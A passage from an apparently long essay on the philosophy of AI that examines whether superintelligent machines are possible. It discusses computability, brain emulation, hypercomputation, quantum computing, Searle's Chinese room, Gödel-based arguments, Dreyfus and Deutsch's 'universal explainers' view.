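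The objection about explanation matters to psychologists but not to engineers, who need only a program that performs as well as a brain. Randomness is not a serious obstacle for them either, because a computer with a physical source of random numbers can choose between two replies with the same probabilities as a person. Continuous quantities are a problem only if thinking depends on unlimited precision, which is unlikely in an organ as noisy as the brain.

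Piccinini also notes that a simulation of a chaotic system soon diverges from the original, because tiny differences grow exponentially. This would rule out predicting exactly what a particular person will do next year. But a weather simulation still produces realistic storms after it stops matching the actual weather, and an emulated mathematician could make different everyday choices from the original while proving theorems just as well.

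There is also a more positive reason to think the brain's functions are computable. The philosopher Judson Webb tried to extend Turing's argument from the clerk to the whole person by assuming that people have only a finite number of internal states. Piccinini objects that Turing's reason for this assumption holds only during calculation, when clerks must be able to tell their own states apart, and that Webb offered no reason from physics. The Bekenstein bound, which Grabowska and Gunia (2024) mention in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, could provide one. It limits how much information a finite region of space can contain, to about 10⁴² bits for an object with the size and mass of a brain.

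If the bound is correct, a brain has a finite number of distinguishable states. A finite table could then list the probability of every next state, given each current state and input, to whatever accuracy matters. A Turing machine can look things up in a finite table, so the brain's functions are very probably Turing-computable in the sense that the argument for superintelligence requires. But the table could have as many as 2 to the power of 10⁴² rows, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a function can be computable even if nobody could build a device that computes it this way.

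### From the thesis to the machine premise

The useful part of the argument has four steps:

1. The brain's contribution to intelligent performance is a function: its starting state and its inputs determine its outputs, or the probability of each output.
2. This function is Turing-computable, so some Turing machine computes it.
3. A universal computer can compute whatever any Turing machine can, given the right program and enough memory and time.
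4. So there is a program with which a universal computer, given enough memory and time, would match the brain's performance.

Only step 2 depends on a version of the Church-Turing thesis, and the version it needs depends on one's view of the mind. *Computationalism Under Attack* describes the orthodox form of computationalism as the view that mental processes are algorithmic. If so, the original thesis is enough. People who think the brain computes in some broader sense need the physical Church-Turing thesis, and people who reject computationalism can still reach step 2 through the simulation claim. Step 3 is a theorem that Turing proved.

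The conclusion in step 4 is much weaker than the machine premise, which requires a usable speed and cost. The distinction between extensional and intensional equivalence, which Greif (2020) applies to minds and machines in *Invention, Intension and the Limits of Computation*, helps explain the gap. Processes are extensionally equivalent if they produce the same results, and intensionally equivalent only if they also produce them in the same way. The four steps guarantee at most extensional equivalence.

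An ordinary computer can check whether a string of a million letters reads the same backwards by comparing the first letter with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on, which takes half a million comparisons. A Turing machine with one tape has to carry each letter from one end of the string to the other, one square at a time, which takes about 500 billion moves. Both compute the same function, but the Turing machine needs about a million times as many steps.

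The extended Church-Turing thesis does address efficiency. In one version, if any device can compute something in T steps, a Turing machine can do it in at most Tᵏ steps, where k is a fixed number for each problem. This would rule out the most extreme slowdowns, but if k were 2, a job of a million steps could still take a trillion. The extended thesis is an empirical hypothesis, and many computer scientists expect quantum computers to refute it.

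### One function at two speeds

Suppose engineers make two emulations of the same brain, one running at a thousandth of human speed and the other at a thousand times human speed. If both receive the same inputs and random numbers in the same order, they give the same outputs in the same order. They compute the same function, so they are equivalent in computability theory.

A problem that takes the original person a year would take the slow emulation a thousand years and the fast one about 8.8 hours. In conversation, a reply that takes the person two seconds would take the slow emulation about 33 minutes and the fast one two thousandths of a second. The fast emulation could do the thinking of a forty-year career in about 15 days, while the slow one would need 40,000 years.

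The difference in energy use could be just as large. Suppose each emulation draws one kilowatt and electricity costs ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A year's worth of thought then costs about 88 cents on the fast machine and about $880,000 on the slow one. In practice, a faster machine would probably draw more power, but the Church-Turing thesis doesn't determine how much more.

The slow emulation fully satisfies step 4, but it would be useless as a surgeon or a negotiator. The fast one would easily satisfy the machine premise and would also be a good start towards a superintelligence. To find out which one resembles the machines people could build, we have to measure brains and computer hardware, including memory, because an emulation that does not fit into the available memory will not run properly at any speed.

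Step 4 also provides no way of finding the program. For any unanswered yes-or-no question in mathematics, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" is correct. The correct program is only one line long, but knowing that it exists doesn't help anyone find the answer. Similarly, a program that matches a human mind could exist without anyone ever finding it, like the superior program in the lost-program world.

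### Hypercomputation

Hypercomputation means computing something that no Turing machine can compute. Copeland describes an imaginary device, the accelerating Turing machine, that could do this. It spends one second on its first step, half a second on its second, a quarter on its third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps within two seconds. To solve the halting problem for a given program, it writes 0 on a special square and then simulates the program. If the program ever stops, the machine changes the 0 to 1. After two seconds, the square holds the answer.

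Müller objects that an infinite series of steps has no last step, so a description of the steps does not determine what state the machine is in afterwards. If someone switches a lamp on and off infinitely many times in a minute, the description does not determine whether the lamp is on at the end. We could add a rule that the special square keeps its value, but Müller argues that such rules lead to contradictions in other cases. A simpler difficulty is that the machine's parts would have to move faster and faster without limit.

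A more sophisticated proposal, by István Németi and his colleagues, uses the effect of gravity on the passage of time. They say it is consistent with accepted physics and that people might one day build such a computer, though nobody has come close.

If hypercomputation were possible, its effect on the argument would depend on where it occurs. John Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human minds can do things no Turing machine can. If the brain were a hypercomputer, step 2 would fail, and no program for an ordinary computer would match the brain on every possible input. The machine premise could still hold, because it requires only an artificial device, and engineers might learn to use the same physical process as neurons. The Bekenstein bound counts against the brain being a hypercomputer, and Piccinini sees little reason to believe that neural mechanisms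 have access to the exotic physical resources that hypercomputer designs require.

If machines could hypercompute and brains could not, the argument for superintelligence would be stronger. Mathematicians could write a program that searches for a counterexample to some conjecture and stops when it finds one. A machine that solved the halting problem could then determine at once whether the conjecture is true. No human could match this method in general, however long they worked. But superintelligence does not require hypercomputation. A system could greatly exceed the best humans without being able to solve the halting problem, since as far as anyone knows humans can't solve it either.

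### Quantum computers

Quantum computers can compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines, though they are sometimes mistaken for hypercomputers. Their basic units, qubits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and it takes 2ⁿ numbers to describe the joint state of n qubits. For 300 qubits this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far too many for any ordinary computer to store, but a Turing machine can still simulate them because it has unlimited memory and time. Grabowska and Gunia add that, despite the length of this description, a measurement can extract at most n bits of information from n qubits.

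Quantum computers can be faster than ordinary computers, but only on certain kinds of problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method for splitting large numbers into their factors that needs far fewer steps than any method then known for ordinary computers. Most researchers do not expect quantum computers to solve the hardest search problems quickly.

If human thinking relied on large-scale quantum computation, an ordinary computer might be hopelessly slow at emulating a brain. The machine premise would then require quantum hardware, which exists but is still hard to scale up. Grabowska and Gunia find no good evidence that intelligence depends on quantum effects. If it does not, machines would not need quantum computers to be intelligent, though they could still benefit from them, most obviously for simulating molecules and materials.

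Grabowska and Gunia also conclude that quantum computers offer no clear path to superintelligence, partly because they cannot pass the limits of the Turing machine. But a machine does not have to pass those limits to outperform people. Their point that the speed-ups are specialised is more persuasive. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, they report that quantum methods can speed up decisions quadratically, which would reduce a million steps to roughly a thousand. However, the learner still has to try things out, and a faster processor does not shorten the wait for its environment to respond.

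## Does the argument fail if computationalism is false?

The argument for superintelligence can survive without computationalism if something else supports the claim that machines can match and exceed human performance. Whether anything does depends on why computationalism is false, and its critics deny very different things. Searle and the biological naturalists deny that computation is enough for understanding or experience. Lucas and Penrose deny that a Turing machine could match human reasoning. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that people think by following rules. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that anyone can model the brain well enough to engineer its equal. Interactionist dualists deny that the brain is a mechanism, because they believe a nonphysical mind intervenes in it.

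### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) directed his Chinese room argument at programs from Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives a burnt one, and storms out without paying. Readers infer, without being told, that he didn't eat it. The programs could draw the same conclusion because they contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

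In the room, Searle follows such a program by hand. The Chinese writing he receives includes a story and questions about it, and he identifies the characters purely by their shapes. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands, and the people outside find both sets of answers equally good. He has everything that the program gives the computer, so if following the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make the computer understand it either. The program doesn't supply intentionality, the property of being about something. Searle knows that the word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but the Chinese characters are only shapes to him.

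According to the "systems reply", Searle is only part of a system that also includes the instructions and the scratch paper, and it is the whole system that understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His answer works only if he must understand whatever any system inside him understands, which some defenders of the reply deny. The dispute is about understanding, not the quality of the answers.

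Searle himself accepted that a system can have human capacities in some area without any intentionality, as his desk adding machine does. An adding machine is much better at sums than its owner, so the same point applies to superhuman capacities. He also held that "only a machine could think", since he regarded the brain as a machine. He objected to the idea that the right program is enough for thinking, whatever runs it.

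In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that computers rising up to kill us are not a real danger, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He granted that appropriate behaviour is enough for flying aircraft or winning at chess, but he thought a malicious motive would have to be real, and that this requires consciousness. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that the danger lies in what the machines do. Hibbard is right about capability. A chess program has no desire to win in Searle's sense, but it still beats its opponents by choosing the moves that a player who wanted to win would look for.

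### Biological naturalism

Searle called his position biological naturalism. Its recent defenders are mostly concerned with consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms, which have to keep regenerating themselves to survive. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and consciousness by whether there is something it is like to be that system. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he writes that AI systems "will surely get smarter still".

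Seth allows that consciousness might be necessary for some forms of intelligence. If so, and if only living things can be conscious, non-living machines would lack those forms of intelligence. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two views among biological naturalists. Some think that computers cannot behave in the sophisticated ways that consciousness requires, while others think that computers could do so and still not be conscious. Only the first view threatens the argument for superintelligence, and it is hard to defend. If frogs are conscious, a frog's behaviour is sophisticated enough for consciousness, so the first view implies that ordinary computers could never match it. Schwitzgebel concedes that computers are not yet particularly good at moving about in a complicated world, but he sees no reason in principle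 why they could not match a frog.

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, make a similar distinction and explain what evidence the more testable view would need. Its defenders must identify something that only biological systems can do and show that it matters for consciousness. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to dendritic integration, the way a neuron combines signals arriving along its branches, but nobody has shown that machines cannot do the part that matters for consciousness. To undermine the argument for superintelligence, the biological feature would also have to be necessary for intelligent performance. Klatzmann and Doerig note that the brain relies on biology even to add whole numbers, but calculators can add them without it.

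Seth's biological evidence weakens one argument for the machine premise. Chalmers and others ask us to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons do. Seth doubts such parts are possible. Neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, which diffuses freely through cell membranes, so the silicon parts would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire to protect themselves from harmful products of their own metabolism, so an exact replacement would need a metabolism too.

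If details like these matter to thinking, a brain emulation must include them and will need much more computation than a simulation with simplified neurons. However, an emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, so it can make a simulated neuron fire at roughly the right times without simulating how the neuron clears waste. Designers who don't copy the brain avoid this problem.

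Engineers might be able to reproduce the biological features. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth thinks that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. So even if some intellectual ability did require consciousness, building a different kind of machine might be enough to achieve it.

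### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose make a claim about performance, so their argument is a more direct threat. It starts from formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, for any formal system S that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and includes basic arithmetic. G is true if and only if S contains no proof of G.

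Suppose S contained a proof of G. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so S could also prove that the proof exists. But that would prove G false, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it contains no proof of G, which means that G is true.

Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem distinguishes people from machines. A machine that produces theorems by following a program corresponds to some formal system. It cannot prove that system's Gödel sentence, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that no such machine is equivalent to a human mind. Penrose developed the argument and concluded that human understanding depends on quantum processes in the brain that no computer can simulate.

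The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the standard objection in 1960. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that conditional statement too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that S is consistent. We may know this about a simple system, but S would have to capture everything a mathematician can prove, and nobody could tell by inspection whether such an enormous program was free of contradictions. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler cases. In 1902, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system Gottlob Frege had spent years building as a foundation for arithmetic. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors, which is true, but they still can't know in advance that none are left.

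Even if Lucas were right, the advantage for humans would be very small. For each machine, there would be some truth of arithmetic that an ideal mathematician could recognise and the machine could not. Its designers could add that truth to its axioms, though the enlarged system would then have a new unprovable sentence. But the machine might still prove everything that human mathematicians have ever proved, and many theorems that they never will. Having an unprovable sentence would never prevent it from being better than us at almost all mathematics, let alone at medicine or engineering. Chalmers adds that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system, whose quantum processes engineers might also use.

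### Dreyfus on rules and skills

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus criticised the early research programme that tried to write down intelligence as explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He argued that people rely mostly on skill. A chess master usually sees what to play without working through a list of principles. Rules can't fully explain this ability, because someone who has a rule must also judge when it applies and when to make an exception. If further rules guide that judgement, applying them takes judgement too, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing already make certain things stand out as relevant.

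This was a good criticism of programs that worked only in carefully simplified settings. But the regress arises only for rules that take judgement to apply, and multiplying two numbers takes none. A neural network trained to recognise faces follows fixed rules of arithmetic, none of which are about noses or eyes. The network can have something like a skill even though every step is computation. So Dreyfus's argument counts against a particular way of programming computers, but not against the broader claim that cognition is a kind of computation. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus could accept that the brain is a mechanism of roughly this sort, in which case artificial systems could work in the same way.

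Dreyfus took neural networks more seriously than symbolic programs, but he and his brother Stuart argued in 1988 that a network might need much of the brain's structure and a human social life to generalise from examples as people do. They may be right that a machine very unlike us would find different things relevant. This matters for tasks such as comforting a friend, where success depends on sharing human reactions or at least predicting them. It matters much less for designing a turbine, where the difference may help the machine notice something engineers have always overlooked.

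### Can anyone model the brain well enough?

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), reject human-level AI on mathematical grounds. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in detail. Its main steps are:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
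3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible, and superhuman machine intelligence is too.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean a system whose behaviour depends on its history, not just on the last step or two. Averaging that behaviour over time and space loses information, and any approximate model of the system drifts away from reality exponentially. They compare building a general intelligence to building a perpetual motion machine.

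Rapaport replies that they have shown at most that nobody can do this with current mathematics. They claim a stronger kind of impossibility, like that of solving the halting problem, but offer no comparable proof. They concede that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but rule out a sufficiently radical discovery, partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport points out that people before Newton and Leibniz could have ruled out calculus in the same way. He also notes that one of the main works they cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

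Rapaport also replies that a machine doesn't need a perfect model of the brain or the world. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that. People manage with partial knowledge, and a model that left nothing out would be too unwieldy to use. Rapaport compares their argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

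The claim that engineers must emulate the brain is the weakest step. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of anything, and people can often make things they can't predict in detail. Anyone can make coffee turbulent by stirring it, even though nobody can calculate exactly how it will flow. Similarly, engineers can train a neural network without a model of a human speaker's brain, by adjusting the network until its outputs are good enough.

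Landgrebe and Smith did consider training. They held that mastery of language is sufficient for general intelligence, but that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. In 2024, Rapaport remarked that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. Performance depends on appropriate responses, whether or not the system understands them. Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right that engineering an intelligence requires an unattainable model, this would count against the attainability premise but would not show that physics rules out superior minds.

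### Interactionist dualism

Interactionist dualists believe that the mind is not physical and that it affects the brain. René Descartes argued for this in 1637, largely on the basis of what machines could not do. He thought a machine might utter words, but could never arrange them to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it. He also thought a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of task, while human reason is a "universal instrument" that works in all sorts of situations. He concluded that reason must belong to an immaterial soul.

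Turing's universal machine is a counterexample to the premise about machines, since it can do any number of different jobs with the same parts by running different programs. Klatzmann and Doerig describe current AI as arguably passing the Turing test, which is close to the conversation test that Descartes expected every machine to fail.

A modern interactionist could hold, without relying on Descartes's argument, that human insight comes from a nonphysical mind that influences our neurons. If so, some neurons should behave in ways that their physical causes don't fully explain. Physiologists have found no good evidence of this, although they are far from accounting for every signal in a brain. If physical processes are enough to produce all our behaviour, dualism doesn't undermine the argument for superintelligence, because a machine could match that behaviour with or without a nonphysical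 mind.

If a nonphysical mind does contribute to our intelligence, Chalmers says, machines may be unable to copy us, but people might find a way to emulate the nonphysical processes or create them artificially. A machine might also get equally good results by another method. For example, interactionists think people use a nonphysical mind to do arithmetic, but calculators, which presumably have none, do it better. To show that superintelligent machines are impossible, an interactionist would have to rule out both emulation and every alternative method, across a wide range of important tasks.

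### Mechanism in place of computationalism

Interactionism is the only one of these positions that denies that physical mechanisms produce intelligent human behaviour. People who accept any of the others can therefore replace the first two premises of the argument with weaker ones:

1. Human intelligent performance is the product of a physical mechanism.
2. An artificial device can match that performance at a usable speed and cost, whether or not it does so by computing.

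The comparison, headroom and attainability premises can stay the same. This version of the argument follows Chalmers's reply to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus that an AI need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. It could be a quantum device, an analog circuit or even cultured neurons.

However, the second premise doesn't follow from the first. In the slow-machine world, for example, the mechanism runs fast only in living tissue. Computationalism provides more support here, because a universal computer can run any program given enough memory and time, so we don't have to find a new physical device for each ability.

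Without computationalism, the argument may also be unable to rely on some of the advantages of software. Seth discusses what the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, in which a computation is inseparable from the particular hardware that performs it. Ordinary computers spend energy on keeping every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, so that a program gives the same results on any machine. Hardware that doesn't do this can be more efficient, but nobody can simply copy what it has learned onto another device. If human-level intelligence required hardware of this kind, engineers might have to train every new machine separately. They might also be unable to make the machines run faster, because a chemical process that depends on exact timing may work only at its own pace, whereas an algorithm gives the same result however much time passes between its steps.

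That would make headroom harder to establish. Running a human-like mind a thousand times faster, or making a million copies of it, might no longer be possible, so the case would depend more on finding a better design. Chalmers recognises that enhanced brains face a similar limit because living tissue can process information only so fast, and he expects faster, non-biological systems to overtake them eventually. But these difficulties affect only abilities that ordinary computers cannot match by any method. A machine could use digital hardware for everything else and keep the advantages of speed and copying there.

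## Can any mind be superior if all universal computers can compute the same things?

A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time. Some people therefore argue that if the brain is a universal computer, no machine could have a thought that is beyond us, because we could carry out the same computation ourselves. Unlike Searle or Penrose, these critics accept computationalism and use it to attack the headroom premise in the case for superintelligence.

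Their reasoning starts from a real difference between universal computers and other devices. A simple pocket calculator can never run a word processor, but a twenty-year-old laptop can run any program that the newest supercomputer can, given enough memory and time. Once a device is universal, a better one differs from it only in speed and memory.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The best-known defender of this objection is David Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computation. In *What is Computation?*, Deutsch (2008) described a universal computer as a single physical object that could perform any computation that any other physically possible object could. He regards the existence of such objects as a fact about physics, not mathematics, and thinks this is why physical objects such as people can understand other physical objects.

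In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he applied this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can create new explanations as people do. His argument has four steps:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any universal computer can emulate the computations of any other.
3. So human brains can think anything that an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory.
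4. Technology can remove any difference in speed and memory.

Deutsch had already made the bolder claim in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. If another kind of being had only more speed or memory than we do, he argues, we could use computers to make up the difference, just as people have long used pencil and paper. He quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If the being had some other advantage that let it understand things we never could, part of the world would have to be permanently inexplicable to us, and he thinks that believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

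### Computing and explaining

Deutsch does not think that every universal computer is a universal explainer. A laptop, for example, is a universal computer but plainly not a universal explainer. In a text on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues from the universality of computation that AGI must be possible, but he does not think this makes the program easy to find. In *Creative blocks*, he argues that the difficulty arises because the function that distinguishes human brains is qualitatively different from all others, and programmers cannot specify it in advance as they can specify what a spreadsheet should do.

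He therefore distinguishes sharply between AGI and ordinary AI. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, he said that the two are almost opposites, since a chess program has to be obedient and creative people are fundamentally disobedient. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that AGIs are people. On this view, an AGI would be our equal because it would have the same explanatory ability as us, and no higher ability exists.

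Deutsch believes in two limits, one on hardware and one on software. The hardware limit rests on Turing's theorem and a well-supported claim about physics. The software limit is a conjecture that the ability to explain things is all or nothing, and that people have it.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch* (2022), an interview about why AGIs would not be fundamentally more intelligent than humans, host Dwarkesh Patel raised a good objection to this conjecture. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level of literacy, meaning they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that some people have such severe brain damage that they would need better hardware, but that a difficulty affecting a quarter of the population must lie in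 the software.

This reply may save the conjecture, but it makes the conjecture much less relevant to superintelligence. If one universal explainer cannot add up a deposit slip and another invents quantum algorithms, then universal explainers can differ enormously in what they achieve. A machine could also be a universal explainer and still outperform Deutsch by as much as he outperforms the people in the survey.

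The main evidence for the conjecture is the success of science, which has explained many things that once seemed inexplicable. But this evidence is biased. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that people are general only within the domains that humans can enter, and that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can do. An idea we could not form would not appear on our list of unsolved problems, so we would not notice that we had missed it.

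Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have a similar dispute. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines "alien concepts" as concepts that affect what a network computes but that humans fundamentally cannot comprehend. Its "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that no such concepts exist, so people could understand everything a network does. A weaker form covers most of the network's behaviour. Even the strong form implies only that a suitable explanation exists. Someone must still find it and have enough memory, attention and time to understand it. Deutsch could therefore be right that people can in principle understand anything, even though there might be a great deal that no one ever does understand.

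### Finite memory and finite lives

Strictly speaking, no human or laptop is a universal computer, because their memory is limited and a Turing machine's is not. This matters even for simple tasks, such as checking whether the brackets in a formula balance, so that each opening bracket has a closing partner. A device with only 100 internal states and nothing to write on cannot do this for every formula. Suppose we give it no opening brackets, then restart it and give it one, then two, and so on up to 100. There are 101 cases but only 100 states, so at least two cases must leave the device in the same state. If we then add to both the closing brackets that would balance one of them, the device gives the same answer for both, and one of the answers is wrong.

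A device with more states can handle deeper formulas, but it also has a limit. Yampolskiy notes in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people often treat humans as unrestricted Turing machines, although researchers who model what humans can compute in practice place them in a much more restricted class. The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann points out that we can model a bacterium with a Turing machine, but this does not mean the bacterium can compute whatever a Turing machine can.

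Deutsch's third step makes an exception for speed and memory because he knows that brains are finite, but that exception is a large one. Tally marks and ordinary numerals can both represent any whole number, so neither system is more general than the other. But writing a million takes a million tally marks and only seven digits in ordinary numerals, and long division is much harder with tally marks.

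Given enough time, a human can compute everything a chess program computes, but this is irrelevant to who would win a game between them. Suppose the program takes ten billion elementary steps to choose a move, which a laptop can do in a few seconds. A person who did one step a second, without ever sleeping, would need 317 years.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen makes this point with an ant. Given billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks, an ant could perhaps work through everything needed to understand human civilisation. But no such ant will ever exist, and even if it did, Gwern says, the understanding would be in the notebooks, not the ant. He also asks how the ant could use the notebooks so well. A real ant would not know what to write in them, and whoever gave it suitable rules would have done most of the intellectual work.

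Deutsch's third step moves from what we can *emulate* to what we can *think*, and Gwern's remark about where the understanding would be points to a gap between the two. According to the systems reply to Searle, the whole room can understand Chinese although the person following the rules does not. If so, a person who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand would only be acting as its processor, and would not understand its thoughts either. Computational universality alone can't show that we can think whatever we can emulate, which is presumably why Deutsch also needs the conjecture about explanation.

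The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that philosophers should pay more attention to the resources a computation uses. He contrasts a giant table of prepared replies with a compact, efficient program that could hold the same conversation. We would hardly call the table intelligent, but we would be much more inclined to call the program intelligent. Minds should likewise be compared by what they can do with the memory they have and before the answer stops being useful.

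### Pencils, computers and enhanced people

Deutsch's defenders answer that people have never had to rely on their brains alone. Writing gave us a larger and more reliable memory, and computers do calculations in a second that would once have taken centuries. If machines become faster or gain more memory, we can use the same technology to improve ourselves.

This may well be correct, but it does not rule out superintelligence. A superintelligence, by definition, greatly exceeds the best humans as they are now. A human mind given enough speed and memory to keep up with such a machine would be a second superintelligence, so the fourth step of Deutsch's argument suggests a way to create one. The argument does support the claim that machines need not stay ahead of people permanently, provided that people can get the same improvements and are willing to have them.

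Existing tools do not provide anything like equality, because the brain remains a bottleneck. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day gets through about 2.6 billion words in sixty years, or some 26,000 books of 100,000 words each. Large national libraries hold millions of books, and a reader with a library card has access to all of them, but cannot remember them all and notice when a fact in one solves a problem in another.

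Tools can get around the bottleneck by doing more of the thinking. A weak chess player who copies the moves of a strong program will beat the world champion. Even if we count the two together as a brilliant chess player, the person contributes almost nothing, and the program would do just as well alone. Deutsch's case is stronger if new hardware becomes part of the person's own thinking, so that the person understands the moves. Nobody knows how far surgeons or engineers could take this with a living brain. It might be harder than building a separate machine, in which case machines could remain superior to people for a long time.

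### Bringsjord's classes of machine

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, uses computability theory differently in *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle*, his 2012 response to Chalmers. He divides systems into classes according to what they can compute. Ordinary computers are in class M2, whose members can compute what Turing machines can. Members of M3 are hypercomputers, which can compute more. As Chalmers summarises it, the main argument is that M2 systems can never create M3 systems, so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. This follows only if a superintelligence would have to be in M3.

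Bringsjord requires this much of a superintelligence apparently because he does not count greater speed or more data as a fundamental advance. He and his co-authors have complained that people who predict superintelligence never say how it would differ from human intelligence, and have dismissed faster processing because it brings no fundamentally new function. Membership of M3 would at least be a clear difference in kind.

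Chalmers replies that intelligence, as ordinarily understood, does not depend on computational class. If humans are in M2, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all are, yet they differ vastly in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of the class. Chalmers is surely right, because by Bringsjord's standard a machine that cured every disease and proved every theorem humans have ever conjectured would be no advance on a desktop computer.

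Chalmers also questions the claim that M2 systems cannot create M3 systems. The theorem applies to a machine that has only its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs, but a robot can also handle objects. In the imaginary universe with a rod whose length encodes an uncomputable string of digits, an ordinary robot could attach a perfectly accurate measuring device to the rod and so build a hypercomputer, even though the robot's own computations would still be in M2. If nature contains no usable uncomputable processes, the robot cannot do this, but then no system can be in M3.

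Bringsjord's secondary argument is that humans are already in M3 while AI is confined to M2, so AI will never even equal us. He has supported the claim about humans elsewhere with arguments from Gödel's theorem, so he faces the same objections as Lucas and Penrose. Bringsjord and his co-authors have also concluded, more modestly, that human-level AI is not *certain*, because it is logically consistent to suppose that humans are hypercomputers and that nothing we build is one. This is true, but consistency is not evidence that the supposition is likely.

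### Can a program create its superior?

Yampolskiy sketches a related argument in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), among several possible objections to self-improving AI. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but it rewrites itself and then solves it. The original program did the rewriting, so the rewriting was the first part of its solution. The original program could therefore solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, the argument is that an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be just as capable as the agent it produces.

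The argument is valid if "can solve" means "will solve eventually, by whatever route". In that sense, physicists in 1900 could already simulate a nuclear reaction, since they could have spent fifty years helping to invent the computer. The conclusion no longer follows if there is a time limit. Suppose a program takes ten hours to solve each problem, and spends 1,000 hours designing a successor that takes one minute. The original would need 100,000 hours to solve 10,000 problems, while designing the successor and running it would take about 1,170 hours in all. The successor is superior in every way its users care about, even though both programs can eventually solve the same problems.

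Algorithmic complexity also does not measure ability, so the fact that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity does not show that it cannot output a more capable one. The algorithmic complexity of a program is the length of the shortest description from which a computer can reconstruct it. The limit arises because, if a program produces a successor without outside information, the original program plus an instruction to run it already describes the successor. But a short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, given an enormous amount of time, while a much longer program could be full of useless random digits.

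According to *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026), a system that rewrites itself with the help of a fixed "oracle" can never decide anything that was not already computable from that oracle. An oracle is an outside resource that answers questions, such as a database or an environment that the system can test. The paper adds that this upper bound does not rule out growth in capability. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), similarly distinguishes repeated self-improvement from unlimited self-improvement. A superintelligence needs only a sufficiently large improvement, so it could stay below such a bound forever.

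### Wiedermann's infinite hierarchy

Wiedermann's 2012 argument is the most surprising of the computability arguments because it begins by denying that there is a highest level of computational power. He thinks the classical Turing machine is a poor model of a mind. It receives its whole input at the start, works on it, stops and retains nothing. Minds keep interacting with their surroundings and develop over time, sometimes in ways that no algorithm determines.

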